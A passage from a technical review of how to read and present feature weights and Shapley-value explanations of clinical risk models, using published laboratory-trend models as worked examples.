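| LDL cholesterol, minimum | 0.30 (6th) | 0.30 (5th) | 0.61 (5th) |

Statisticians disagree about whether to standardise indicators. *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis* points out that a change of one standard deviation makes no sense for a yes-or-no variable such as treatment. Wurm and Reitan (2025), in *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses*, quote the stronger view that standardising such variables is "nonsense", and cite others who would ignore standardised weights altogether. *Suggested guidelines in reporting results from mediation analysis, standardized or unstandardized?*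 instead recommends ranking predictors by standardised weights, because raw weights depend on the units.

The best case for rescaling is an example in *Funding sources and breast cancer research frame*, where a made-up word occurs in 3 of 48,448 documents, all three with government funding. A model that predicts government funding from words would give this word a very large weight, even though the word has no bearing on the other 48,445 documents. Its standard deviation is 0.008, so even a weight of 5 comes to only 0.04 per standard deviation.

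Much of this dispute can be settled by deciding what the ranking is for. The weight per standard deviation measures how far a feature spreads patients' log-odds across the whole population. The raw weight of an indicator measures the difference in log-odds between a patient with the trend and one without. A rare trend can therefore greatly change the predictions for the few patients who have it while adding little to the spread across the population. For a list that readers will apply to individual patients, Gelman's scale is the better default, though he concedes that it can overstate rare indicators. If the order changes between scales, as it does here, the list should include a note of the change.

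### Regularisation and rare trends

So far the rescaling has left the fitted model alone. With regularisation, the choice of scale also changes the fit, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, work out what happens to 0/1 features. In the simplest case, a linear regression with uncorrelated features and no noise, a true positive weight *w* comes out as

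$$\hat{w}_{L1} = \max\!\left(0,\; w - \frac{\lambda}{n\,q(1-q)}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_{L2} = w\cdot\frac{n\,q(1-q)}{n\,q(1-q)+\lambda},$$

where *n* is the number of patients, *q* the share with a 1, and λ the strength of the penalty. The product *q*(1 − *q*) is largest at 50% and falls towards zero for rare features, so the penalty hits rare features hardest. Suppose three indicators all have a true weight of 1, and λ is just strong enough to shrink the most common one to 0.80.

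| Share of patients with a 1 | Weight under L1 | Weight under L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.43 |

A top-weight list from this L1 model would rank the 10% indicator well below the 50% one and leave out the 5% one, although all three have the same effect.

Larsson and Wallin found the same pattern in simulations with 500 observations and 1,000 binary features. Without rescaling, L1 consistently gave a weight of zero to a feature that was 1 in 99% of cases, even though its true weight was 1. Correlation between the features did not change this bias. Scaling also affected the weights in one of their real datasets. They fitted an L1 model to standardised features and noted the five with the largest weights. When they instead divided each feature by its largest absolute value, those five features all had weights of zero.

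Dividing each indicator by its variance removes the bias under L1, and dividing by its standard deviation removes it under L2. Both changes make the weights of rare indicators noisier. No rescaling works for the elastic net, which combines the two penalties, so the modeller has to adjust the penalty for each feature instead.

Razavian and colleagues mention standardising only the test results, so their trend indicators presumably entered the model as zeros and ones. An indicator present in half the patients would then need four times the weight of a standardised numeric feature to lose the same fraction of its weight to the L1 penalty. Some trends may be missing from the lists simply because few patients had them. The penalty would also have worked against "glucose, decreasing" ranking first on the renal list, which makes that ranking more credible as a description of the model.

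### Reading all the lines for one test together

An odds ratio describes a change in one feature while the other 89 stay the same. This is often impossible for features computed from the same results, since a patient's glucose cannot start falling while the latest value stays the same.

Take a patient whose glucose has been exactly average throughout the window, and a second patient who is identical except that the last result is one standard deviation lower. The "decreasing" indicator switches to 1 and contributes −1.099. The latest value is now −1, which contributes +0.485, and so is the minimum, which contributes +0.251. The maximum and the "increasing" indicator do not change. The total is

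−1.099 + 0.485 + 0.251 = −0.363,

an odds ratio of 0.70. At a fall of about 1.5 standard deviations the effects cancel out, and a fall of two standard deviations raises the odds by 45%. The striking figure of 0.33 therefore applies in full only to a tiny fall. A reader who took the first line alone would get the size of the effect wrong for most falling patients, and its direction wrong for those with the steepest falls.

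The two LDL cholesterol lines look contradictory. According to the weight on the minimum (+0.304), high LDL raises the predicted risk, and according to the weight on the latest value (−0.254), it lowers it. Simple algebra resolves this:

$$0.304\,\text{min} - 0.254\,\text{latest} = 0.050\,\text{min} - 0.254\,(\text{latest}-\text{min}).$$

On the right, the first term represents a patient's general LDL level and the second how far LDL has risen above its lowest point. Raising every LDL result by one standard deviation adds only 0.05 to the log-odds, while a latest value one standard deviation above the minimum subtracts 0.254. The negative weight on "LDL, increasing" (−0.216) is consistent with this, and a patient with both that feature and such a latest value has an odds ratio of about 0.63. A rise in LDL from its lowest point thus lowers the predicted risk, and the general level has little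 effect.

The general level of LDL appears to have little effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain because the maximum of LDL is not among the 20 listed features. The maximum's weight could be as large as 0.12 in either direction, so the effect of the general level could be anywhere from −0.07 to +0.17. The weight on the rise also depends on which value is used as the reference point. If it is the latest value, the same sum becomes 0.050 × latest − 0.304 × (latest − min), which changes the weight on the rise but leaves the predictions the same.

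The chloride lines work similarly. The latest value has a weight of 0.499 and the maximum has a weight of −0.177, so their combined contribution is 0.322 × latest − 0.177 × (maximum − latest). A higher latest value raises the predicted risk, and a larger drop from the maximum lowers it.

Researchers can also choose such a form before fitting. *Regression models for linking patterns of growth to a later outcome*, a study of infant growth and childhood overweight, uses a baby's size at birth and the change in size up to six weeks as predictors. Because the model includes the change, the weight on birth size describes babies who were bigger throughout the six weeks. A laboratory model could likewise use a level and the change from that level instead of two overlapping levels. If the model has a penalty, however, the two forms will no longer give identical predictions, because the penalty applies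 to different weights.

These readings assume that "minimum" means the patient's lowest result, which is hard to confirm for the 2016 lists. In one version of their 2015 models, Razavian and Sontag left months without a test at zero, which is the average value after standardisation. If a minimum includes those zeros, it can never be above average, and a patient whose LDL was always high gets an "LDL minimum" of exactly average. The researchers' released program, *train_and_validate.lua*, exports the monthly values for a logistic regression in another programming language, but contains no code for the minimums, latest values or trend indicators. Anyone building such features should check that the calculation excludes empty months.

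### Faults in the presentation

Each published list has 20 lines, with zeros filling the remainder if the model has fewer than 20 non-zero weights. The list for the billing code "need for vaccination against viral hepatitis" has nine non-zero weights, the one for dry macular degeneration (an eye disease) has eight, and the one for cardiomyopathy has 12. Sodium and calcium are listed with zero weight in all three, so a hurried reader could conclude that they are top features when the models do not use them.

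The lists are in order of size, so every weight after the first zero must also be zero. The hepatitis list reaches zero after nine features, which means that the model uses only nine of its 90 features and the list shows all of them. The renal list stops at 0.121, so it may leave out up to 70 smaller nonzero weights.

The test names are cut off after the first word or so. "Carbon" stands for carbon dioxide, which in blood is mostly bicarbonate. "Alanine" and "Aspartate" are the liver enzymes alanine aminotransferase and aspartate aminotransferase, although alanine and aspartate are themselves amino acids. "Cholesterol.in" is LDL cholesterol. The most confusing label is "Urea", which stands for both urea nitrogen and the ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine. Both appear in the list for atrial fibrillation, so that list has two lines for "Urea, latest value", one with a weight of −0.082 and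 the other with −0.011. Readers can tell them apart only by the LOINC codes, the international identifiers for laboratory tests, which the researchers printed after each name.

Smaller formatting flaws add to the confusion. The hyphen in front of each feature ("-latest value") looks like a minus sign. The weights are cut to six characters including the sign, which leaves four decimals for positive numbers and three for negative ones. One entry for atrial fibrillation reads −0.000 because its weight is negative but too small to show in three decimals.

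### Rules for labels, units, signs and length

Most of these problems are easy to avoid. Each label should give the full name of the test, its code, the summary and the window. The label for a trend indicator should also state its numerical rule, such as "last result above the first".

Every line in a published list needs its own unit. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model*, a study of blood clots after surgery for brain injury, does this well. Its table labels the odds ratio of 3.78 for a limb injury score "Per SD increase", and the odds ratio of 2.05 for a poor grade of general health as a comparison with patients in better grades. Each weight also needs a number beside it, which is the standard deviation in ordinary units for a numeric feature and the share of patients with a 1 for an indicator. Readers can then convert the list to another scale and see whether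 the order holds.

Here is how the invented creatinine model from the first section might look, assuming that the indicator is 1 for 55% of patients.

| Feature (window: 36 months) | Unit | Weight | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (LOINC 2160-0), latest result | 0.4 mg/dL (1 standard deviation) | +0.80 | 2.23 |
| Creatinine (LOINC 2160-0), last result above first | yes or no; yes for 55% | +0.50 | 1.65 |

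A paper should state explicitly that a positive weight raises the predicted probability of the named outcome, because sign errors are easy to make. *Machine learning models' assessment* prints a formula for the odds with a stray minus sign that would reverse the effect of every weight, right before a correct formula for the odds ratio. Writing out one patient's calculation would expose such an error. The wording used to describe a sign also matters. The blood-clot study calls magnesium "protective" because its weight is negative, but the weight shows only that the model predicts fewer clots at higher magnesium levels.

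A list should stop at the last non-zero weight, or at a cut-off that the author states together with the number of non-zero weights left out. If one feature of a test is listed, the others from that test should appear beside it, even if they fall below the cut-off, because their weights only make sense together. The complete set of weights, with the intercept and the standardisation constants, fits easily in a supplement. For the renal model, that would have been 90 weights, one intercept, and a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 18 tests, or 127 numbers in all.

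## Explaining one patient's prediction: from weights to contributions and Shapley values

A feature's effect on one patient's prediction depends on its weight and on how far the patient's value is from average. In the renal model, chloride has the second-largest weight but adds nothing to the prediction for a patient with average chloride. Very high creatinine may account for most of a patient's predicted risk, even though creatinine's weight is only the fourth-largest.

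### The contribution of one feature

In a linear model, the contribution of a feature is its weight times the distance between the patient's value $x$ and a reference, usually the mean $\mu$ over all patients:

$$\text{contribution} = w\,(x-\mu)$$

Contributions are in log-odds. Over all features, they add up to the difference between the patient's log-odds and the average log-odds.

Razavian and colleagues did not publish the means, so this example assumes them. The assumed mean is 0 for latest values, because the researchers standardised the test results, and 0.3 for maximum creatinine, because a patient's highest result tends to lie above their other results. It is 0.20 for each trend indicator, which means that 20% of patients have that trend. Patient D is invented and has a high maximum creatinine, somewhat raised glucose and neither trend.

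| Feature, in global order | Weight | Assumed mean | Patient D | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, decreasing | −1.099 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.22 |
| Chloride, latest | 0.499 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.20 |
| Glucose, latest | −0.485 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.44 |
| Creatinine, maximum | 0.484 | 0.3 | 2.8 | +1.21 |
| Carbon dioxide, increasing | 0.450 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.09 |

Patient D's own list starts with maximum creatinine, latest glucose, falling glucose, latest chloride and rising carbon dioxide. Falling glucose, the top entry of the global list, is only third here. Together these five contributions raise the log-odds by 1.10, which triples the odds.

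"Glucose, decreasing" has a negative weight, but it raises Patient D's predicted risk relative to the average because Patient D's glucose did not fall. The average log-odds include the lower predicted risk of the 20% of patients whose glucose did fall. If half of all patients had falling glucose, this contribution would be +0.55 and would rank second. If the reference were a patient with no trends, it would be zero. A local list therefore needs to state which reference it uses.

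Contributions do not depend on units, because a change of unit multiplies $x-\mu$ by some factor and divides the weight by the same factor. Once the model has been fitted, the choice of whether to standardise an indicator therefore does not affect a patient's list, although it determined which feature ranked first in the global list.

### Shapley values: averaging over orders

For trees and neural networks, researchers mostly use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. For a prediction, this means revealing the patient's features one at a time and crediting each with the resulting change in the model's expected output. That change can depend on which features have already been revealed, so a feature's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders.

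Let $F$ be the set of all $M$ features and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

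Suppose a small model gives log-odds of −1 if creatinine is both high and rising, and −3 otherwise. Each condition holds for 20% of patients, independently of the other, so the average output is −2.92. For a patient who meets both conditions, revealing one raises the expected output to −2.6, and revealing the other then raises it to −1. The condition revealed first therefore gets 0.32, and the second gets 1.60. Each condition's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, 0.96, and the two values add up to the 1.92 difference between this patient's output and the average.

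*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced this approach to many machine-learning researchers under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The paper proves that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must sum to the prediction, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) objects that this uniqueness means little in practice, because the proof applies only once someone has chosen $v$, and different choices give very different results.

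The choice of $v$ comes down to what to put in place of the unknown features. The simplest option is marginal filling, which draws their values from the overall distribution of patients, regardless of the known features. In a linear model this gives

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\mu_j.$$

Revealing feature $i$ replaces $w_i\mu_i$ with $w_ix_i$ and leaves every other term unchanged. The change is $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ in every order, so the Shapley value, which is the average over orders, equals the linear contribution. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula but give the starting value as $b$. The correct starting value is $b+\sum_j w_j\mu_j$, which equals $b$ if every feature has a mean of zero. When the two values differ, a display that starts from $b$ will not add up to the prediction. The formula also applies only to log-odds. Shapley values can divide up the probability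 instead, but because the logistic curve is not a straight line, the change from revealing a feature then depends on the order.

### Tree models and global rankings

With 90 features there are $2^{90}$ possible sets $S$, about a billion billion billion, so no one computes the formula directly. Decision trees allow a shortcut called TreeSHAP, because each leaf depends only on the few features tested on the path to it. The algorithm calculates for each leaf how often a random order of features would lead there, without listing the sets. For unknown features, it either uses values from a sample of other patients or follows both branches of a split, weighting each by the share of training patients who took it. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many trees, so its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values.

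Researchers rank features globally by averaging the absolute values of each feature's Shapley values across patients. They often accompany these rankings with SHAP summary plots, which show the distribution of each feature's effects across patients, including their direction. *Pre-AF 13* (2026), a risk score for atrial fibrillation, uses such plots.

In a linear model, a trend's mean absolute SHAP value depends on how many patients have the trend. If a share $q$ of patients has it, those patients each get a contribution of size $(1-q)|w|$ and the others get $q|w|$, for an average of $2q(1-q)|w|$. For a normally distributed feature with a standard deviation of 1, the average is $0.80|w|$. In the renal model, if 20% of patients have falling glucose, the trend scores 0.35 and comes fourth, behind latest chloride (0.40) and the latest glucose and maximum creatinine (both 0.39). If only 5% had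 it, it would score 0.10 and rank much lower, yet it would contribute −1.04 for each of those patients, probably the largest contribution in size. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value therefore puts rare trends at an even greater disadvantage than a ranking by weight per standard deviation.

### When the latest value always equals the maximum

Conditional filling, the alternative to marginal filling, draws the unknown values only from patients who share this patient's known values. The two methods give similar results for unrelated tests but can differ greatly for several summaries of the same test.

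Suppose a model uses only the maximum creatinine, with its weight of 0.484, and the latest value equals the maximum in every patient, as it does when each patient has had only one test. Patient D's log-odds are then 1.21 above average. The table shows how far the expected output is above average when only some features are known.

| Known features | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
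| None | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Latest value | 0 | 1.21 |
| Both | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With marginal filling, knowing the latest value never changes the expected output, so the latest value gets 0 and the maximum gets 1.21. With conditional filling, the latest value reveals the maximum, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole 1.21. Each comes first in half the orders, so both get 0.605.

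Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same example with two yes-or-no features to argue for marginal filling, on the grounds that a feature the model ignores should get no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found that conditional filling gave credit to all ten features in their linear model of diabetes progression in 442 patients, although the model used only three. They prefer to fill in unknown features from a single reference patient, which also gives unused features no credit.

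Marginal filling is often called "interventional", which is easy to misread in medicine because the intervention is only a change to a number in the model's input. Janzing and colleagues state that their argument requires no assumption about what causes what outside the computer, so a large interventional SHAP value for creatinine does not mean that lowering creatinine would help the patient.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling and used marginal filling only as an approximation, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. The main argument for conditional filling is that marginal filling creates impossible patients. For example, it can combine one patient's latest creatinine of 3.0 with another's maximum of 1.1. This is harmless in a linear model, which applies the same formula to every input,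 but a tree or neural network was not trained on such patients, and its output for them may be arbitrary. *DynSHAP* (2026), which presents a method for survival models that update over time, gives an example in which conditional filling produces more realistic patient trajectories.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue for marginal filling when the aim is to learn what the model does with its inputs, and for conditional filling when the aim is to learn which measurements carry the information behind the prediction. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) reaches the same conclusion.

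To support marginal filling, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loan applications and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the mean, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the marginal value of a feature in a linear model is exactly how much the log-odds change when that feature is set to its mean.

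Their experiment in favour of conditional filling is more informative. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of them, and fitted a model with an L1 penalty. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one because it gave credit to genes that the penalty had dropped in favour of a correlated gene. However, a penalty combining L1 and L2 made the model itself spread its weights over correlated genes, so a researcher looking for associations can get some of the same benefit by changing the penalty.

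Conditional values also depend on which features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality in 25,535 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the other features received less. In a laboratory model, a test with five interchangeable summaries would have its credit split equally among them. The values are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if no other patient in the data shares any of this patient's exact values, conditioning on a single feature leaves only this patient, and all features get equal credit. One can condition on similar values instead, but there is no clear rule for how similar they should be.

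The chloride weights in the renal model (0.499 for the latest value, −0.177 for the maximum) show how each version can mislead. Take a patient tested once whose chloride is two units above the mean, and suppose again that the two features are equal in everyone. Marginal filling gives +1.00 to the latest value and −0.35 to the maximum, which correctly reflects the weights but makes it look as if high chloride both raises and lowers the risk. Conditional filling gives each feature +0.32, which hides the weights' opposite signs.

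For most readers, it is better to give the whole test one contribution. The chloride features together add 0.64 under either version, if the model has no other chloride features. Treating them as a single feature also solves most of the problem of impossible patients, because marginal filling then takes the latest value, minimum and maximum from the same person. *DynSurvX* (2026) does something similar for survival predictions. It first gives each test's whole trajectory one Shapley value, then calculates how much each time interval contributed.

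Many papers state only that they used SHAP, not which version. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes TreeSHAP as using marginal filling. However, Sundararajan and Najmi report that Scott Lundberg, TreeSHAP's author, told them the original algorithm assumed features distributed as in the tree itself. Janzing and colleagues note that the software later changed. A paper should therefore name the filling method and the patients who supplied the values. Credit under either version does not prove that a feature is linked to the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows that a feature unrelated to the outcome can get credit under both.

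### Explaining a change in risk

Doctors who follow a patient over time often want to know why the predicted risk has gone up since they last looked. In a linear model, the mean cancels out and each feature accounts for

$$w\,(x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose Patient D's latest chloride rises from 0.4 to 1.6 and nothing else changes. Chloride then raises the log-odds by 0.60. The maximum creatinine still tops the current list with a contribution of 1.21, ahead of chloride with 0.80. A doctor who saw only that list might look for a kidney problem that was already there before the rise.

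A moving observation window can also change the prediction without a new test. If Patient D's highest creatinine result becomes older than 36 months and the next-highest is 1.3, the maximum drops by 1.5 and the log-odds fall by 0.73. The display should show that an old result left the window, because otherwise it looks as if the patient has improved.

*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) presented explaining such changes as a new problem. Using intensive care records, the study predicted death in hospital and simulated an alert when the risk rose by at least half, to 20% or more, after a doctor's round 12 hours into the stay. Its best method compares the patient's actual results with a version that replaces each new result with the last one from before the round. The method moves from the old values to the new ones in small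 steps, measures how sensitive the prediction is to each result along the way, and multiplies the average sensitivity by the change in that result. In a linear model, this reduces to the formula above.

One intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly rated the results that each method picked for 40 alerts. They judged 57% of this method's top three results to be signs of deterioration, against 24% for random picks. But simple statistics on how strongly each abnormal result is associated with death reached 52%, and with only 40 alerts the confidence intervals overlap widely. The experiment also used one model to raise the alerts and others to explain them, so the ratings show that the chosen results looked clinically relevant, but not that they caused the alerts.

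One case illustrates the benefit of comparing patients with their own past. A patient's diastolic blood pressure had fallen from 72 to 55 and mean pressure from 95 to 74. Neither new value was alarming in itself, but the method that makes this comparison picked both, and the raters agreed with its choice. The statistical method picked an oxygen saturation of 100%, which had not changed. Hardt and colleagues suspect that this value is associated with death only because ventilated patients often have it.

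Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, apply Shapley values to the same problem. They compare the prediction before and after the newest set of measurements and divide the difference among the features just measured. A feature treated as unknown keeps the patient's previous value, so the method needs no population average as a reference. They average each feature's contribution over 25 random orders of the features, then rescale the contributions to add up to the exact change in the prediction.

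The DeltaSHAP paper tested its method on a neural network that predicts deterioration in intensive care. The test removes the highest-ranked new measurements one at a time and adds up how much the prediction changes. DeltaSHAP scored 22.59 and the next-best method 13.95, the 62% improvement reported in the abstract. The published scores are multiplied by 10,000, so the predicted probability actually changed by about 0.0023 and 0.0014. On a second dataset, for sepsis, DeltaSHAP beat the next-best method by only 13%.

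The test also favours DeltaSHAP, because both replace removed measurements with the previous value. When Kim and colleagues used zeros inside DeltaSHAP instead, its score fell to 8.49, below several older methods. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the choice of reference. The claimed 33% reduction in time is also doubtful, because it compares 0.02 seconds with 0.03, while another table in the same paper gives 0.05 seconds for DeltaSHAP with the same settings. No clinicians rated the explanations, and the method misses delayed effects of earlier results.

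A simpler option is to compute ordinary SHAP values at both moments and subtract. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Delta-XAI* that the differences add up exactly to the change in the prediction if the reference stays fixed. They also adapted 14 existing methods to explain changes and proposed a new one that did better on most measures, but they did not compare it with DeltaSHAP.

Subtraction works well only if the values are stable. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) compared SHAP-type attributions five minutes apart for two intensive-care patients and found large differences, although little should have changed in so short a time. This is less of a worry for a logistic regression on summary features, because a feature's contribution can change only if its value does.

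## Checking whether the list describes the model

Faithfulness means how well an explanation describes what a model computes. A linear model's weights are as faithful as an explanation can be, because together with the intercept and the standardisation constants they give every prediction exactly. No Shapley ranking of a neural network can do this.

The argument holds only for the complete set of weights from the model that makes the predictions. Published lists often leave out some weights or come from a different model. For neural networks, researchers often remove features and measure how much worse the predictions become, but the result can depend heavily on whether they retrain the model after removing the features.

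### What the unlisted features could add

The smallest weight on the renal list, ignoring signs, is 0.121, so each of the 70 unlisted weights could lie between −0.121 and 0.121. The absolute values of the 20 listed weights add up to 6.1, and those of the other 70 could add up to as much as 8.5. Regularisation may have set many of the unlisted weights to zero, but Razavian and colleagues do not report how many.

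These sums overstate the danger, because many small effects partly cancel. If all 90 features were uncorrelated, the unlisted ones could account for at most about a third of the variance in patients' log-odds. But the summaries of one test are strongly correlated, and three features with equal weights that rise and fall together add three times as much variance as three uncorrelated ones.

Seven of the 18 tests, including albumin, potassium and bilirubin, do not appear in the renal list. Suppose that the latest, minimum and maximum albumin each have a weight of −0.12. For a patient whose albumin has been two standard deviations below average throughout, these three values add 3 × 0.12 × 2 = 0.72 to the log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds, but the list would not show that the model used albumin.

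The way to find out is to score patients with the listed features alone. For each patient in the test set, the modeller keeps the listed features and sets the others to their means:

$$\text{truncated log-odds} = b+\sum_{\text{listed}}w_jx_j+\sum_{\text{unlisted}}w_j\mu_j$$

The modeller then compares this score with the full one. If the two AUCs are close, the listed features alone rank patients about as well as the whole model does. Predicted risks for individual patients can still differ greatly even when the AUCs are equal, so a paper should also report the typical and largest differences, and the number of patients who cross a treatment threshold. The modeller has to keep the original weights, because refitting them would let the listed features compensate for the missing ones, and the test would then describe a new model.

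*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, describes a similar check called "sufficiency", the drop in the prediction when only the top features remain. Its counterpart, "comprehensiveness", is the drop when the top features are removed. A list can do well on comprehensiveness but badly on sufficiency, because removing the top 20 features may ruin the predictions even though those 20 cannot reproduce them without the other 70.

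Only someone with all the weights and the patients' data can run the truncation test, so the people who publish the list need to run it. A list that includes every non-zero weight doesn't need the test. The atrial fibrillation list, with 17 non-zero weights, completely describes a model with an AUC of 0.687, while the neural networks in the same study reached 0.736.

### A list from a stand-in model

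The 2016 lists describe the study's logistic regressions, although its neural networks predicted better. How much this matters depends on the disease. The table compares the regression with an ensemble that combines the neural networks' predictions.

| Diagnosis | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.007 |
| End-stage renal disease | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.034 |
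| Heart failure | 0.739 | 0.792 | 0.053 |
| Enlarged prostate with urinary symptoms | 0.648 | 0.747 | 0.099 |
| Elevated prostate-specific antigen | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.627 | 0.768 | 0.141 |

For type 1 diabetes, the regression ranks patients about as well as the networks, though the two may still use the tests differently. For prostate cancer, the published list describes a regression that is not much better than chance. Its top entry is minimum total cholesterol (weight −0.293). The list doesn't help explain why the networks scored 0.768 when the regression scored 0.627.

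One possible explanation is that the networks inferred each patient's sex, which was not an input. Suppose that half the test patients are women, and that a model separates men from women perfectly but uses no other information. It ranks every man with prostate cancer above all the women and, on average, above half of the other men. Its AUC is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, close to what the ensemble achieved. The networks also gained on ovarian cysts (from 0.660 to 0.719) and vaginitis (from 0.692 to 0.747). However, they gained just as much on migraine, which affects both sexes, so sex probably doesn't explain all of the gains. Studying the regression's weights can't show whether the networks relied on sex, but computing the AUC for prostate cancer among men only would largely settle the question.

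Other stand-in models are trained to imitate the complex one. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model explained 92% of the variance in those predictions but only 67% of the variance in actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in actual costs, and a linear regression trained directly on them explained 78%.

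The 67% looks too low. If both linear models were the best possible fits to the same people, these figures would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network from 87% to about 98%, so part of the shortfall probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the copy. But even the linear regression trained on the costs reached only 78%, so it is still true that a linear copy can match most of what a network does and miss the part that made the network worth using.

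A copy's accuracy also varies from case to case. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, studied local stand-ins, simple models fitted to a network's behaviour around a single case. In an artificial problem with two features, Burger chose 50 cases to which the network gave a probability of about 50%. Over the whole neighbourhood of a case, the stand-in's average squared error was 74% lower than that of a constant guess. Close to the case, where the explanation was supposed to apply, it was only 26% lower. A stand-in for a hospital model should therefore be tested on the patients whose predictions it will explain. If those are mostly high-risk patients, a good match across the whole population is weak evidence that the stand-in matches the model for them.

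### Blanking age and retraining without it

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same feature that seem to contradict each other. The researchers collected 2.78 million results of 39 common laboratory tests from 3,905 patients at a Munich hospital. Of these, 1,855 had multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and 2,050 had ovarian cancer. The researchers trained a transformer, a neural network that processes the days with measurements as a sequence. It uses 10 to 30 days of results to estimate which of 162 diagnoses doctors will newly record over the next 720 days.

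For comparison, the researchers fitted gradient-boosted trees to 443 features, nearly all of them summaries such as the latest value, minimum, maximum and slope of each test. Across the 91 diagnoses with at least ten events in the test set of 390 patients, the transformer had a mean AUC of 0.734 and the trees 0.710. Most of the advantage came from rare diagnoses. The difference was 0.038 for diagnoses with 10 to 24 events, 0.008 for those with 25 to 59 and 0.002 for those with 60 or more, so summary features lost almost nothing for common diagnoses. The researchers think the transformer did better on rare diagnoses because it learned all 162 diagnoses together, while each diagnosis had its own tree model, which had little to learn from if the diagnosis was rare. On records from a Boston hospital, both approaches scored 0.626.

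Lübberstedt and colleagues used masking to find out which inputs the transformer relied on. They set one test's values to zero on every day, along with the flags that mark those values as present, and measured the change in AUC without retraining. They then did the same for all 780 pairs of inputs.

| Diagnoses | Masked input | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Glucose | −0.036 |
| Kidney disease | Estimated kidney filtration (eGFR) | −0.043 |
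| Kidney disease | eGFR from a second formula | −0.039 |
| Kidney disease | Both eGFR values | −0.086 |
| Myelodysplastic syndromes (bone-marrow disorders) | Red blood cell count | −0.046 |

A doctor would expect most of these results. The last one, the largest drop for any single input, is based on only four patients with the disorder, so it could easily be due to chance. Masking neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, had no measurable effect on predictions of bacterial infection, which was less expected. The researchers suggest that over two years the model detects general frailty more than a temporary shortage of these cells.

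For cardiovascular disease, masking age harmed the predictions more than masking any laboratory test. But when the researchers retrained the model without age, the median AUC across diagnoses rose by 0.004. They do not report a separate retraining result for cardiovascular disease, and accuracy for that diagnosis may have fallen. Still, both findings can be true because the model has another way to obtain a patient's age.

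Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex. In one widely used formula, eGFR falls by about 7% per decade of age if creatinine stays the same. A network that receives both creatinine and eGFR can therefore estimate age. A retrained model can learn to do this, but the masked model cannot because its training is over and it still relies on the age input.

The outside data support this explanation. The model trained without age lost 0.024 on a US myeloma registry that had no eGFR values. It also lost 0.013 on the Boston records, which did include eGFR, so eGFR seems to substitute for age less well outside the hospital where the model was trained.

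Masking measures how much the existing model depends on an input, while retraining measures how much accuracy a new model would lose without it. A hospital worried about errors in its age field needs the masking result, but a developer deciding whether to collect age needs the retraining result.

For linear regression, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, work out how far apart the two measures are. They shuffle a feature's values among patients, which on average raises the mean squared error by $2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Setting the feature to its mean costs half as much. The losses from masking and retraining are then

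$$\text{masking: } w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) \qquad\qquad \text{retraining: } w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)\,(1-R^2)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. For a feature unrelated to the others, the two losses are equal. If the others predict 95% of its variance, retraining costs only a twentieth as much as masking, and if it is an exact duplicate, retraining costs nothing. The formulas do not carry over exactly to AUC or to neural networks, but the pattern does.

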